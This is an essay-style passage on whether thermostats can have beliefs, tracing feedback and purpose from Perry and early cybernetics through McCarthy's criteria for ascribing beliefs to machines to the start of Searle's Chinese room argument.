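# Does a thermostat have beliefs?

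## How a thermostat works, and what it means to say that it believes something

A thermostat keeps the temperature of a room near a chosen value by switching a heater on and off. It is a feedback controller, a device that measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. The idea dates back to at least 1624, when the French scholar Nicolas-Claude Fabri de Peiresc credited the inventor Cornelis Drebbel with a furnace that would hold whatever heat its owner wanted. The workings of a thermostat are well understood, which makes it a convenient test case for theories of mind. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and the philosopher John Searle thought the remark was enough to refute the theory behind it. Both sides can agree on every detail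 of the mechanism, so their disagreement must be about what belief is or what the word "believes" means.

### The device and its loop

The traditional wall thermostat senses temperature with a bimetallic strip, which consists of two thin layers of different metals, often brass and steel, bonded together. Brass expands more than steel when heated, so the strip curls towards the steel side as the room warms and uncurls as the room cools. The free end of the strip carries one half of an electrical contact. In a cold room the two halves touch, current flows, and a relay or a gas valve starts the furnace. Turning the dial moves the strip relative to the other half of the contact, which changes the temperature at which the two halves touch. This target temperature is called the set point.

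A thermostat that switched at exactly one temperature would turn the furnace on and off every few seconds. Manufacturers therefore build in a dead band, a range around the set point in which the thermostat leaves the furnace as it was. A small magnet beside the contact creates this band by holding the contact shut until the strip has curled far enough to pull free. In McCarthy's example the heat goes off one degree above the set point, comes on one degree below it, and stays as it is in between.

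Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C. The contact is closed and the furnace is on. The furnace stays on as the room warms past 20 °C, until at 21 °C the strip pulls free and the furnace stops. The room then cools, and the furnace stays off until the contact closes again at 19 °C. So at 20 °C the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at 19 °C or 21 °C. The thermostat's only memory is the position of the contact, which stores one bit.

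Part of the feedback loop is outside the thermostat. The furnace warms the air, the air warms the strip, and the strip stops the furnace. If someone opens a window, the room loses heat faster and the furnace burns for longer, although no part of the thermostat detects windows. The thermostat also doesn't detect whether the furnace is lit. If someone cuts the wire to the furnace, the strip still curls and uncurls as the air temperature changes.

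### Belief, desire and the possibility of error

Philosophers class belief and desire as propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a proposition, such as "the room is cold." People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, one person may believe that the room is cold while another wants it to be cold. Saying that a system believes a given proposition is called belief ascription.

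Such states have intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something, not acting on purpose. A woman who expects a letter has a thought about that letter, even if nobody ever posted it. A stone in the sun is warm, but its warmth is not about the sun. It is harder to say whether the curl of a bimetallic strip is about the temperature. The curl varies regularly with the temperature, and much of the later argument concerns whether such variation is ever enough to make a state about something.

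Belief and desire differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Someone who finds no milk in the fridge should give up the belief that there is some, but if they want milk, they should go to the shop rather than give up the desire. The thermostat has a rough counterpart to each attitude. The strip changes to match the room, and the furnace changes the room to match the dial, so anyone who ascribes attitudes to the device will naturally locate the belief in the strip and the desire in the dial. These counterparts resemble belief and desire in the direction of causation, but whether anything in the device *should* match anything else is a separate question.

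Beliefs can also be false, as when someone thinks on a Wednesday that it is Tuesday. A thermostat can do something similar. If a lamp underneath it heats the strip, the strip curls, the contact opens, and the furnace stays off in a freezing room. One could say that the thermostat falsely believes the room is warm, or that the strip has responded correctly to its own temperature. On the second description the device never errs, and a state that cannot be wrong is a poor candidate for a belief. The first description needs some reason to think that the strip's position is about the room and not just the strip. The obvious reason is that the manufacturer and the householder want it to track the room, but in that case they set the standard of correctness.

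People also disagree about whether belief comes in degrees. On a graded account, a system can have beliefs to a greater or lesser extent. On a threshold account, it has none until it meets some condition, such as consciousness, language, the ability to learn, or a stock of connected beliefs. Neither account settles by itself whether a thermostat has beliefs. A threshold could be low enough to include it, and a graded account could place it so close to zero that ordinary speakers are right not to bother attributing beliefs to it.

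### Three things that "literally believes" can mean

A person who asks whether a thermostat literally believes the room is cold may be asking about language, specifically whether people who say this use "believes" in its ordinary sense or as a metaphor, as when someone says an old car hates cold mornings.

The question "Does a thermostat have beliefs?" can also be about whether the thermostat's state is the same kind of state as a person's belief. The word "belief" could apply literally to both even if they are different kinds of state. Jewellers, for example, use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both are literally jade, although they differ in chemical composition.

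Or the question may be whether the thermostat has beliefs regardless of any observer's interests. A dandelion in a lawn is literally a weed, but only because gardeners do not want it there, whereas its flowers are yellow whatever gardeners want. Someone could consistently hold that "the thermostat believes the room is cold" is a plain truth in ordinary English, that the thermostat's state has little in common with a person's belief, and that the sentence is true only relative to somebody's interest in explaining the heating.

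People who disagree about thermostats often answer different questions from this set. McCarthy asked when it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine. His test was whether the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person, so his question is closest to the one about ordinary meaning. Searle asked what a system has regardless of observers. An argument can succeed on one of these questions without affecting the other side's claim. The literature on agency has a similar split. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, note that some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say they only behave as if they were agents. Their own approach leaves open whether "true" agency requires something more.

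### Purpose and feedback, 1917 to 1950

The dispute began with purpose, the desire half of the belief-desire pair. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry (1917), in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, distinguished things that merely tend towards an equilibrium from things that tend to maintain one. A candle flame regains its shape after a gust only because the gust has stopped; the flame does nothing to counteract it. In a house with a furnace and a thermostat, however, a change in temperature triggers a mechanism that offsets the change. Perry wrote this pattern as O₁ + Eₐ − Oᵣ = O₁, where O₁ is the original state, Eₐ is what the environment adds to it, and Oᵣ is what the response cancels. He thought it irrelevant that people had designed the heating, because such a mechanism could in principle have arisen in nature.

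Yet Perry would not say that the thermostat acts for the sake of the temperature. He argued that it responds because of the stimulus, according to a fixed rule that happens to keep the temperature constant. The response would occur *because of* its result only if the result determined whether the response happened. If an electrician connects the contact backwards, for example, the furnace burns in a hot room and keeps burning, because the device has no way to change its response. Perry did not think the choice of words mattered much. He allowed that it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature "good" and an open window "bad", but he found it more convenient to keep such terms for adjustments that can themselves be modified.

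A quarter of a century later, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow took a more generous view in a seven-page essay. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, places it at the foundation of cybernetics, a field that grew up around feedback and complex systems. The essay came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an aircraft would be by the time an anti-aircraft shell arrived. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback.

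Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, set themselves to look only at what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring its internal structure. They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and then divided it up:

- Behaviour is active if the object is itself the source of the energy in its output. A thrown stone and a soaring bird are passive.
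- Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the gap between the object's present state and the goal governs what the object does next.
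- Teleological behaviour is predictive if it extrapolates. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba merely follows the source.

A frog's strike at a fly is not in the teleological class, because it is over too quickly for the frog to correct it on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues also wrote, somewhat inconsistently, that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Perhaps they meant that the frog must at least see the fly before it strikes.

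"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) does not mention thermostats, but a whole heating system fits its class of purposeful, non-predictive feedback behavior well enough. The system burns its own fuel, is controlled by the error in temperature, and makes no predictions. The unit on the wall does not fit, because it is passive. The room's heat bends its strip, and the energy that its contact switches stays outside the unit throughout. The essay classifies a soaring bird as passive for the same reason. So if anything here has a purpose in the essay's sense, it is the furnace and thermostat together.

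The proposal was attractive partly because it made teleology, or explanation by purpose, respectable again. Teleology had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one. Feedback avoids this problem because the present gap between a torpedo's course and its target moves the rudder.

It is less clear whether Rosenblueth and colleagues thought purpose exists independently of observers. Their phrase "may be interpreted" suggests that they did not. But they also called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", unlike a clock, which has no final condition to reach, or a gun, which anyone can fire at random. They held that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. When a person lifts a glass of water, they select the goal, and the muscles follow without separate commands. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition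 of purpose was vague, even "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because it was useful.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" draws its best evidence that its account is useful from medicine. A machine that steers towards a moving light with too little damping overshoots, corrects too hard, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do much the same when they carry a glass to the mouth, and the paper suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. That is a substantive hypothesis, and it supports the claim that arms and machines can share a control structure. It supports the claim about purpose less well. A patient who is spilling the water plainly still means to drink it, so he still has his purpose even though his control has failed. When the machine misses, the light counts as its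 goal because somebody designed the machine to hit it.

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" seven years after it was published, when Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had given it a wide audience. He argued, in part, that its definitions were too broad. If behaviour is any change with respect to surroundings, then a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The essay also did not define "correlation", a word that ordinarily covers any mutual relationship. A clockwork toy that runs across the floor and stops against a wall would then qualify as purposeful, since it has its own energy, a final condition and a definite relation to another object, and nothing prevents an onlooker from interpreting the wall as its goal. Requiring negative feedback helps only if the definition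 still refers to a goal. Taylor offered as equivalent a version without one, in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. A falling parachute fits that version, because its speed produces the drag that slows it.

He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without assuming human purposes. Why is the heating system's goal 20 °C, rather than burning gas or clicking twice an hour? Perry's distinction partly answers this. If a disturbance changes the temperature, the system restores it, but nothing restores the rate of clicking. An observer could discover this without asking the householder. But the strip's temperature passes the same test at least as well as the room's, and the lamp example shows that the two can differ.

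In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether the car had a human driver or mechanical sense organs and controls. It probably makes no difference to the analysis of the steering. The example is weaker beyond the steering, because a driver who learns that he is chasing the wrong man may brake, whereas a simple homing mechanism cannot respond to that news. Rosenblueth and Wiener could fairly answer that braking is also behaviour, so their method covers it, but then the driver and the mechanism no longer behave alike.

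They also complained that their critic had given no account of purpose himself. He accepted the criticism and proposed that an agent behaves purposefully when it desires something and acts in a way it believes will bring that about. On this view, feedback could never establish that a thermostat has a purpose, because the thermostat would first need a desire and a belief. But he did not require the belief to be conscious. He said that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

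## McCarthy's argument that thermostats have beliefs (1976–1979)

Taylor's definition requires a thermostat to have a desire and a belief before it can have a purpose, and McCarthy was willing to ascribe both to it. He wanted to build intelligent programs and expected that they would have to ascribe beliefs to people and to other machines. A program that plans trips, for example, must keep track of what a travel agent or an airline's reservation computer knows. McCarthy therefore needed rules for when it is correct to ascribe beliefs, and he tried them first on thermostats.

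### From the drafts to the paper

McCarthy's sentence about thermostats appears in a partial draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* dated 29 April 1976. In that draft he also listed three sentences that a thermostat can believe and described a stuck valve in his house. He kept the same reasons and criteria in the next draft, a month later. When the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory issued the paper as a memo in March 1979, the claim was the same, but McCarthy had expanded his defence of it. He had given the thermostat a goal, checked the ascription against his criteria for belief, added a clause so that stones would have no beliefs, and considered a thermostat whose wires had been cut.

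From the start, McCarthy distinguished between whether ascribing mental qualities such as beliefs to a machine is legitimate, useful or logically required. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us see how the machine is built, explain or predict what it does, fix its faults or make it better. He doubted that logic ever forces us to ascribe such qualities, even to people, although a short statement of what we know about a machine may need mental terms or something with the same structure. McCarthy thought that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is therefore easy but not very useful.

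The test for legitimacy is harder to apply than it looks. If someone says that Anna believes the room is too cold, a listener can infer that she may fetch a jumper, that she will probably say so if asked, and that she would reconsider on seeing a thermometer at 25 °C. If the sentence is about a thermostat, the listener can infer little more than that the heat will come on. McCarthy could answer that the extra inferences about Anna depend on her other beliefs and wants, which the listener takes for granted, and that this one belief contributes the same thing in both cases. That answer works only if a belief can have its content without those other beliefs and wants. McCarthy intended to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, because he thought existing machines had "rather varied little minds". He declined to argue with anyone who insisted that a machine must also do X before it can have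 any mental qualities, and so in effect set aside most threshold accounts without trying to refute them.

### Reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program with a known listing

McCarthy asked why anyone should mention beliefs when they have a program's complete listing and can find out what it will do by simulating it together with its environment. He gave five reasons in 1976 and had added the last of these six by 1979:

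1. We may know the program but be unable to observe its present state, and what we can find out about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
2. A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may lack the initial conditions or the laws of the environment. Working out what a program with certain beliefs will do may need no computer at all.
3. Beliefs may let us derive general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could give us.
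4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. One can often diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look in the code only for how that belief arose.
6. The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in belief.

McCarthy had in mind cases like the time-sharing systems of the 1970s, which divided one computer among many users. If such a system will not run a user's program, perhaps it believes that the user has just had a turn or has used up his quota. A person can often test these hypotheses while knowing little about the system's internal workings.

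McCarthy's most extreme example concerns robots built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a simple rule determines whether each cell is on or off at the next step. These robots could know the whole physics of their world and its exact starting state, but they could not simulate that world fast enough to catch up with the present. There could be no general shortcut for predicting the future either, because a robot that had one could predict its own future and then act differently. McCarthy claimed that a robot competing with others would have to predict them by assuming that they act in ways they believe will achieve their goals, but he admitted that he had no idea how to prove this.

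McCarthy pointed out that all six reasons are epistemological, because they concern the limits on what we can know and compute. He could accept the mathematician Laplace's view that the positions and velocities of all particles would describe the universe completely. But he argued that nobody ever has that information about a program or a cup of coffee, so we also need terms for the information we do have.

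Few of the six reasons apply to a wall thermostat. Anyone can take off the cover and see whether the contact is closed, and a simulation takes a few lines of arithmetic. The reasons also show only that talking of beliefs is useful to people with little time and partial knowledge. Someone can accept all six and still ask whether the machine has any beliefs. McCarthy does at least treat people and machines alike here, since an observer who knew the state of every particle, as Laplace imagined, could also predict people without mentioning their beliefs.

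### Definition relative to an approximate theory

McCarthy blamed many of the difficulties in defining mental terms on weak methods of definition, and he proposed two more. (In the 1976 draft he called them new, with a note that novelty was "not absolutely guaranteed".) The first is definition relative to an approximate theory. Take a detailed theory T, which describes the world by a state s, and a rougher theory T′, which describes it by a state s′. The predicate atp(s,T′) is true when the rough theory applies in state s, and corr(s,s′) is true when s′ corresponds to s. Wherever the rough theory applies, there is a corresponding rough state:

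∀s (atp(s,T′) ⊃ ∃s′ corr(s,s′))

Some quantities occur in both theories and agree, so that f(s) = f′(s′) whenever s′ corresponds to s. But T′ may contain quantities that correspond to nothing in T. Even if someone defines them in T, the definitions will often seem arbitrary, because people have used these quantities only within T′.

The cases McCarthy knew of all involve counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a theory has three quantities x, y and z, each equal to 1, and a fourth, u = f(x,y,z), with f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. Within the theory, if x were 2, then u would be 5, because x can change while y and z stay the same. In the world, changing x might also change y. McCarthy compared this to two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. When they watch the film and agree that he should have bent his knees, they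 rely on a shared theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine a whole alternative world.

In the thermostat's case, the rough theory can describe its belief, its goal and the signal it sends. Then "if it had believed the room was OK, it would not have sent for heat" has a definite truth value, because we can change the belief, keep the goal and read off the signal. No single physical arrangement of its parts corresponds to that change. The contact might have been open because the room was warmer, because a lamp was heating the strip or because dirt was keeping the two halves apart. McCarthy accepted this consequence, writing that a useful concept such as deliberate action "may seem to vanish if examined too closely".

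McCarthy hoped to separate internal questions, which have technical answers within a theory, from the external question of whether the theory as a whole is justified. "Does the thermostat believe the room is too cold at 18.5 °C?" would then be an internal question and easy to answer. Whether to use a theory that gives thermostats beliefs is an external question, and the case for such a theory is weak because the detailed theory of the strip and the contact is so easy to use.

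### The belief predicate and its criteria

McCarthy's second method applies directly to belief. If we know how a machine is built, we can write down a belief predicate B(s,p), a rule that determines which sentences p the machine believes in each state s. We choose the language of these sentences for our convenience. The machine doesn't have to represent them internally, so we can use English sentences for the beliefs of a dog or a corporation.

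B depends on the machine's state rather than its behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues had set out to ignore internal structure, but McCarthy thought that behavioural definitions suit mental qualities badly, because one quality can stop another from showing. For example, he wrote that he might think someone thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

A rule for one machine is easy to make up, so something must distinguish good rules from bad ones. McCarthy thought it impossible to give a single formula B(W,M,s,p) that would state what any machine M in any world W believes. Instead he introduced a predicate that applies to belief predicates. β(W,M,B) means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W, where "good" means that the beliefs B ascribes are the ones we would expect M to have, whether or not they are true. He called this a second-order structural definition. It gives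 criteria for judging a whole set of ascriptions at once:

- Obvious consequences: the beliefs in a given state should include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of their number.
- Reasonable change: new beliefs should follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or come in as communications or observations. The set should not change too rapidly.
- Consistency: the beliefs should be as consistent as possible, although we may sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent ones to machines and people.
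- Rational action: some beliefs may express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...". The machine should then do what it believes will achieve them, and the more of its behaviour we can explain in this way the better.
- Communication: if the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
- Introspection: sometimes we shall want to ascribe beliefs about the machine's own beliefs, for example that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
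- Economy: we should prefer fewer beliefs and fewer changes of belief, as long as they account for the machine's behaviour and its internal changes.

If several predicates pass, McCarthy proposed that a machine believes p in state s when all the "reasonably good" ones agree that it does. The rule must also require at least one such predicate, because otherwise every sentence would count as a belief when there were none. McCarthy did not expect much disagreement among the good predicates, and compared the task to solving a cryptogram. Code-breakers never prove that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the cryptogram is very short. A thermostat has only a few states, so, as with a very short cryptogram, several good predicates may fit it and disagree about what it believes.

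### The example with numbers

McCarthy's simplest belief predicate for a thermostat uses only three sentences, which describe the room as too cold, too hot or "OK". He assigned these beliefs to the device's states "in the obvious way" and attributed to it the goal "The room should be ok". In his account, when the thermostat believes the room is too cold or too hot, it sends the furnace a message saying so.

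Take the thermostat from the earlier example, which turns the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. Suppose the room starts cold, warms up and cools again:

| Room temperature | Belief | Message | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 °C | The room is too cold | "Too cold" | On |
| 19.5 °C | The room is OK | None | On |
| 21.2 °C | The room is too hot | "Too hot" | Off |
| 20.5 °C | The room is OK | None | Off |
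| 18.9 °C | The room is too cold | "Too cold" | On |

The thermostat has the same belief and the same goal at 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, yet the heater is on in the first case and off in the second, so something has to store whether the heater is on. If the thermostat's messages are brief signals, the heater stores this by staying in the state set by the last message. The thermostat then needs no memory, which fits McCarthy's remark that it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or off.

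A bimetallic thermostat sends no separate messages. Its one bit of memory is the position of its contact, which is closed at 19.5 °C and open at 20.5 °C, and neither position corresponds to "The room is OK".

One could get three states out of the device by dividing the strip's temperature range at 19 °C and 21 °C. But "The room is OK" would then stand for a range within which changes in temperature make no difference to the furnace. A predicate with two sentences suits this device better. The thermostat believes that the room needs heat when the contact is closed, and that it does not when the contact is open. Over the five readings this belief changes twice, while McCarthy's changes four times, and it matches the state of the furnace at every reading. McCarthy preferred fewer beliefs and fewer changes, so by his own standard the two beliefs are the better choice. His three beliefs would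 suit a thermostat with separate signals for "too cold" and "too hot", which an electronic one might have. A thermostat with two beliefs still has beliefs, so his general claim stands, but the assignment of beliefs to states is less obvious than he suggested.

### Checking the ascription against the criteria

McCarthy compared the three-sentence predicate with his criteria in one short paragraph of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He found that the thermostat's beliefs are consistent, arise from observation and lead it to act in accordance with its goal, and that the thermostat does not reason.

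The last remark is all McCarthy offered on obvious consequences. If the room is too cold, it is obviously not too hot, but "The room is not too hot" is not one of the three sentences. We could add it and others, such as "The room is not OK", but the account would be less economical. The additions would not change how we expect the thermostat to behave, so this criterion makes no real difference here.

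The ascription does well on the criterion of reasonable change, because each new belief comes from the sensor. The dead band keeps the heater from switching on and off rapidly, but the belief can still flicker between "too cold" and "OK" at the edge of the band. The two-sentence version avoids this flicker, which is another small advantage.

McCarthy was right that the thermostat's beliefs are consistent, but his reason, that they are independent of one another, is odd. As English sentences they are not independent, since a room that is too cold cannot also be too hot or OK. They never conflict because the predicate ascribes only one of them at a time. Perhaps he meant that the device does not derive any of them from another, which is true. Or he may have been thinking of them as unanalysed symbols in a formal language, where any combination is possible, but then nothing makes the first symbol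 mean that the room is too cold. Either way, consistency is easier for a thermostat than for a person, who has to keep thousands of beliefs in some kind of order.

The criterion of rational action, that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals, is harder to meet. The thermostat has the goal that the room should be OK and the belief that the room is too cold, and it sends for heat. For that to be rational in McCarthy's sense, it must also believe that sending for heat will warm the room, and he gave it no such belief. He could add one, but it would be the same in every state and no evidence could change it, because the device responds by a fixed rule, as Perry had pointed out. The alternative is to weaken the criterion so that the action only has to suit the goal, which is probably what McCarthy meant when he asked that behaviour be "somewhat rational". This weaker criterion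 is close to what Rosenblueth and colleagues already meant by purpose.

McCarthy did not quite settle how to treat communication either. He described the thermostat as sending the furnace a message that the room is too cold. This is an assertion the thermostat believes, so it meets his communication criterion. In the next paragraph, however, he wrote that it communicates only commands, which his discussion left out. A closed circuit could count as an assertion or a command. The thermostat has no introspective beliefs, but this does not count against it because McCarthy required them only "sometimes".

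In the 1979 paper, McCarthy made the criterion of economy more exact. If predicate B₂ ascribes every belief that B₁ does and some more, and B₁ accounts for all the same state changes and outputs, we should prefer B₁. A stone that does not change or behave leaves nothing to account for, so the rule favours ascribing it no beliefs. It does not favour this for the thermostat, because an empty set of beliefs does not explain why the heat came on at 18.5 °C. The physics of the strip does explain it, but McCarthy's rule compares sets of beliefs with one another, not with physics, and if knowing the physics were enough to rule out beliefs, a complete neuroscience would rule them out for people.

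This defence works, but it also allows beliefs to be ascribed to many other things. A stone warms up in the sun, and a predicate on which a warm stone believes "It is sunny" would account for that internal change. The empty predicate, which ascribes no beliefs, leaves it unexplained. The ascription does badly on the criterion of rational action, since the stone does nothing to serve a goal. But McCarthy presented most of his criteria as preferences, set no minimum standard for meeting them, and thought they should stay rather vague. Much then depends on whether the empty predicate counts as reasonably good for the thermostat. If it does, the thermostat has no beliefs by McCarthy's own rule, which requires the good predicates to agree, because one of them ascribes none.

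McCarthy's best argument for ascribing beliefs to thermostats rests on his preference for predicates that apply to a whole family of machines. Manufacturers can build thermostats with bimetallic strips, tubes of mercury or electronic sensors, which have little in common physically. McCarthy observed that the belief structure is more constant across the class of possible thermostats than the mechanisms for measuring and representing temperature. "It believes the room is too cold, so it sends for heat" applies to all of them, unlike a description of their materials. This is a real generalisation, but one could also state it without the word "believes", by saying that each device has a state that depends on temperature and controls the heat. The argument therefore supports the pattern McCarthy described more than it supports calling that state a belief.

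### Separate beliefs about actual and desired temperature

McCarthy also considered a slightly more complex predicate, under which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He was unsure which predicate was better, but he preferred the more complex one for considering errors in the thermometer.

Two possible faults show why. Suppose a householder sets the dial to 20 °C and the heat goes off at 19 °C when it should go off at 21 °C. The strip may have drifted, so that it responds as though the room were two degrees warmer than it is, or the dial may have slipped, so that the real set point is 18 °C. Using the three sentences, we would say in both cases that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is too hot. Using the more complex predicate, we can say that the thermostat with the drifted strip falsely believes that the temperature is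 21 °C, while the one with the slipped dial correctly believes that it is 19 °C but believes that it should be 18 °C.

The two faults produce the same behaviour, and can be told apart only by examining the strip and the dial. So the example supports McCarthy's preference for definitions in terms of structure. The example also gives the dial a clearer role. Under the simple predicate, the goal is always that the room should be OK, and turning the dial changes which rooms count as OK. Under the complex one, turning the dial changes what the thermostat believes the temperature should be.

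This ascription is less economical because it requires a separate belief for every temperature the strip can register, and those beliefs change all day. McCarthy thought that radically different but equally good ascriptions would be rare, because otherwise we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we say about our acquaintances. That may be true of acquaintances, who do and say a great deal that an ascription has to fit. But the thermostat now has three candidate ascriptions, and the choice among them depends partly on whether one wants to explain the heating or repair it.

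### The limits McCarthy set

McCarthy was liberal about which machines have some mental qualities, but he tried to be conservative about ascribing any particular quality. He held that a thermostat has no opinions about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and that it does not believe that it believes the room is too hot. In a later draft article, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), he added that there is no reason to think it believes it is a thermostat.

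McCarthy defined free action relative to a theory in which a machine does X because it believes "I should do X now". The action is free if the machine would not have done X had it believed "I shouldn't do X now". A thermostat with no beliefs about itself never believes that it should do anything, so the definition cannot classify its switching as free or forced.

McCarthy also did not require the thermostat to understand the concept "too cold". He wrote that the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language, not the thermostat's. In the 1983 draft he compared this to saying that a dog wants to go out, which does not imply that the dog can put together the thought "I want to go out" from its parts. The comparison makes the ascription more modest. But if nothing in the device corresponds to the word "room", McCarthy's criteria still do not clearly settle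 whether its state concerns the room or only the strip.

He also denied that having beliefs is mainly a matter of complexity. Cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them, and he thought the same might be true of a computer's basic hardware without its program. He did not explain why, but his criteria suggest an answer. Most of what a car does can be explained by the driver's goals and what the driver has noticed. The exceptions are parts such as the thermostat in its cooling system, and then the beliefs would belong to the part. Similarly, bare hardware will run any program, so the goals change with the program. In a note on a related point, McCarthy thought that the problems humans face largely determine how their intellects work, so a Martian or a machine with the same problems would need similar structures. He cited a 1971 paper by the philosopher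 Daniel Dennett for similar views.

### The stuck valve and the cut wires

McCarthy's main practical example came from his own house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and a third controlled the furnace that heated the water. When it got too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the water but couldn't because the valve was stuck. (Every version from 1976 to 1979 calls this the "downstairs controller", although the heat was upstairs. This looks like a slip, unless he meant a controller that happened to be installed downstairs.) The plumber came once to find the trouble and again when the new valve arrived.

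The example shows how talk of beliefs can organise a search for a fault. If the thermostat has a false belief, someone looking for the fault would check the sensor. If its belief is true but the room is still at the wrong temperature, they would check further along, at the valve. A heating engineer would draw the same distinction just as briefly without mentioning belief. So the example shows that the mental vocabulary works, but not that anyone needs it for a system this simple.

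The example also shows what the system lacked. McCarthy saw no reason to say that it *knew* it couldn't shut off the water, so it could not report the failure or allow for it. He and his household allowed for it by turning off the whole system until the house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. He wrote that the system was physically capable of doing the same but did not have "the knowledge or the will". A better system would know whether its attempted actions had succeeded. Even the word "tried" overstates what his system did, because a thermostat that controls one valve has only one way of achieving its goal, and he explained in the 1983 draft that trying is an important notion for machines with several.

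By 1979 McCarthy had added a more difficult case, a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He wanted to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because that knowledge might help someone repair it. He argued that we are entitled to distinguish, in our language, between a broken temperature control system and a mere collection of parts.

The strip still bends as the room cools, but this has no effect, so the criterion of rational action no longer supports the ascription. The ascription now rests on the fact that the device is *supposed* to control a furnace. An identical strip and contact on a workbench, which nobody has ever meant to use for heating, would go through the same motions, but McCarthy's approach would give no reason to ascribe knowledge to it. His notation, β(W,M,B), can accommodate this because it includes the world as well as the machine. But the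 difference between the two devices lies in what people intend for them, and McCarthy called his justification for distinguishing them "our excuse". By contrast, a paralysed woman who feels cold and cannot reach the heating knows that the room is cold whatever anybody intends for her.

### Partly a provocation

McCarthy wrote that ascribing beliefs to thermostats is unnecessary for studying them, because we can understand them well without it, and that its intellectual benefit in this case is "modest". He still maintained that the ascription was legitimate, partly "as a provocation" to people who regarded all talk of machine beliefs as sloppy. His serious reason was that a simple machine makes it clearer what ascribing beliefs involves.

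McCarthy was still defending the claim that thermostats have beliefs in 1983, when he cited the instructions for an electric blanket. The manufacturer had warned customers not to put the control on a radiator, because it would then "think" that the entire room was hot and let the bed get too cold. McCarthy thought the word was correct and helped customers get the best use out of the blanket. This is better evidence that ascribing beliefs is useful than anything he offered for thermostats in 1979, because these customers could predict what the control would do without knowing how it worked. The evidence is not overwhelming, though, because a warning that the control measures only the air next to it would have helped them about as well.

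In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy compared leaving out simple cases like the thermostat to starting the number system at two because nobody needs to count nothing or a single thing. Mathematicians have found that the system works better with zero and one included. The comparison is good up to a point, but mathematicians accept zero because it obeys the same laws of addition as the other numbers. The corresponding laws for belief would be McCarthy's criteria, and the thermostat satisfies some of them only because it has too few beliefs to violate them. It satisfies the criterion of rational action only if we relax that criterion or attribute to the thermostat a belief about heaters that nothing could change.

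## Searle's rejection and the replies to it (1980–1996)

McCarthy had meant the remark about thermostats partly as a provocation. Within a year, Searle (1980) quoted it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* and told anyone who expected a theory of mind from artificial intelligence to think about what it implied. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed his paper with more than two dozen commentaries and his response, and the thermostat came up several times.

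### The Chinese room and the passage on thermostats

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some characters to others by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions. He follows the rules and passes back characters that, unknown to him, answer the questions as well as a native speaker would. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

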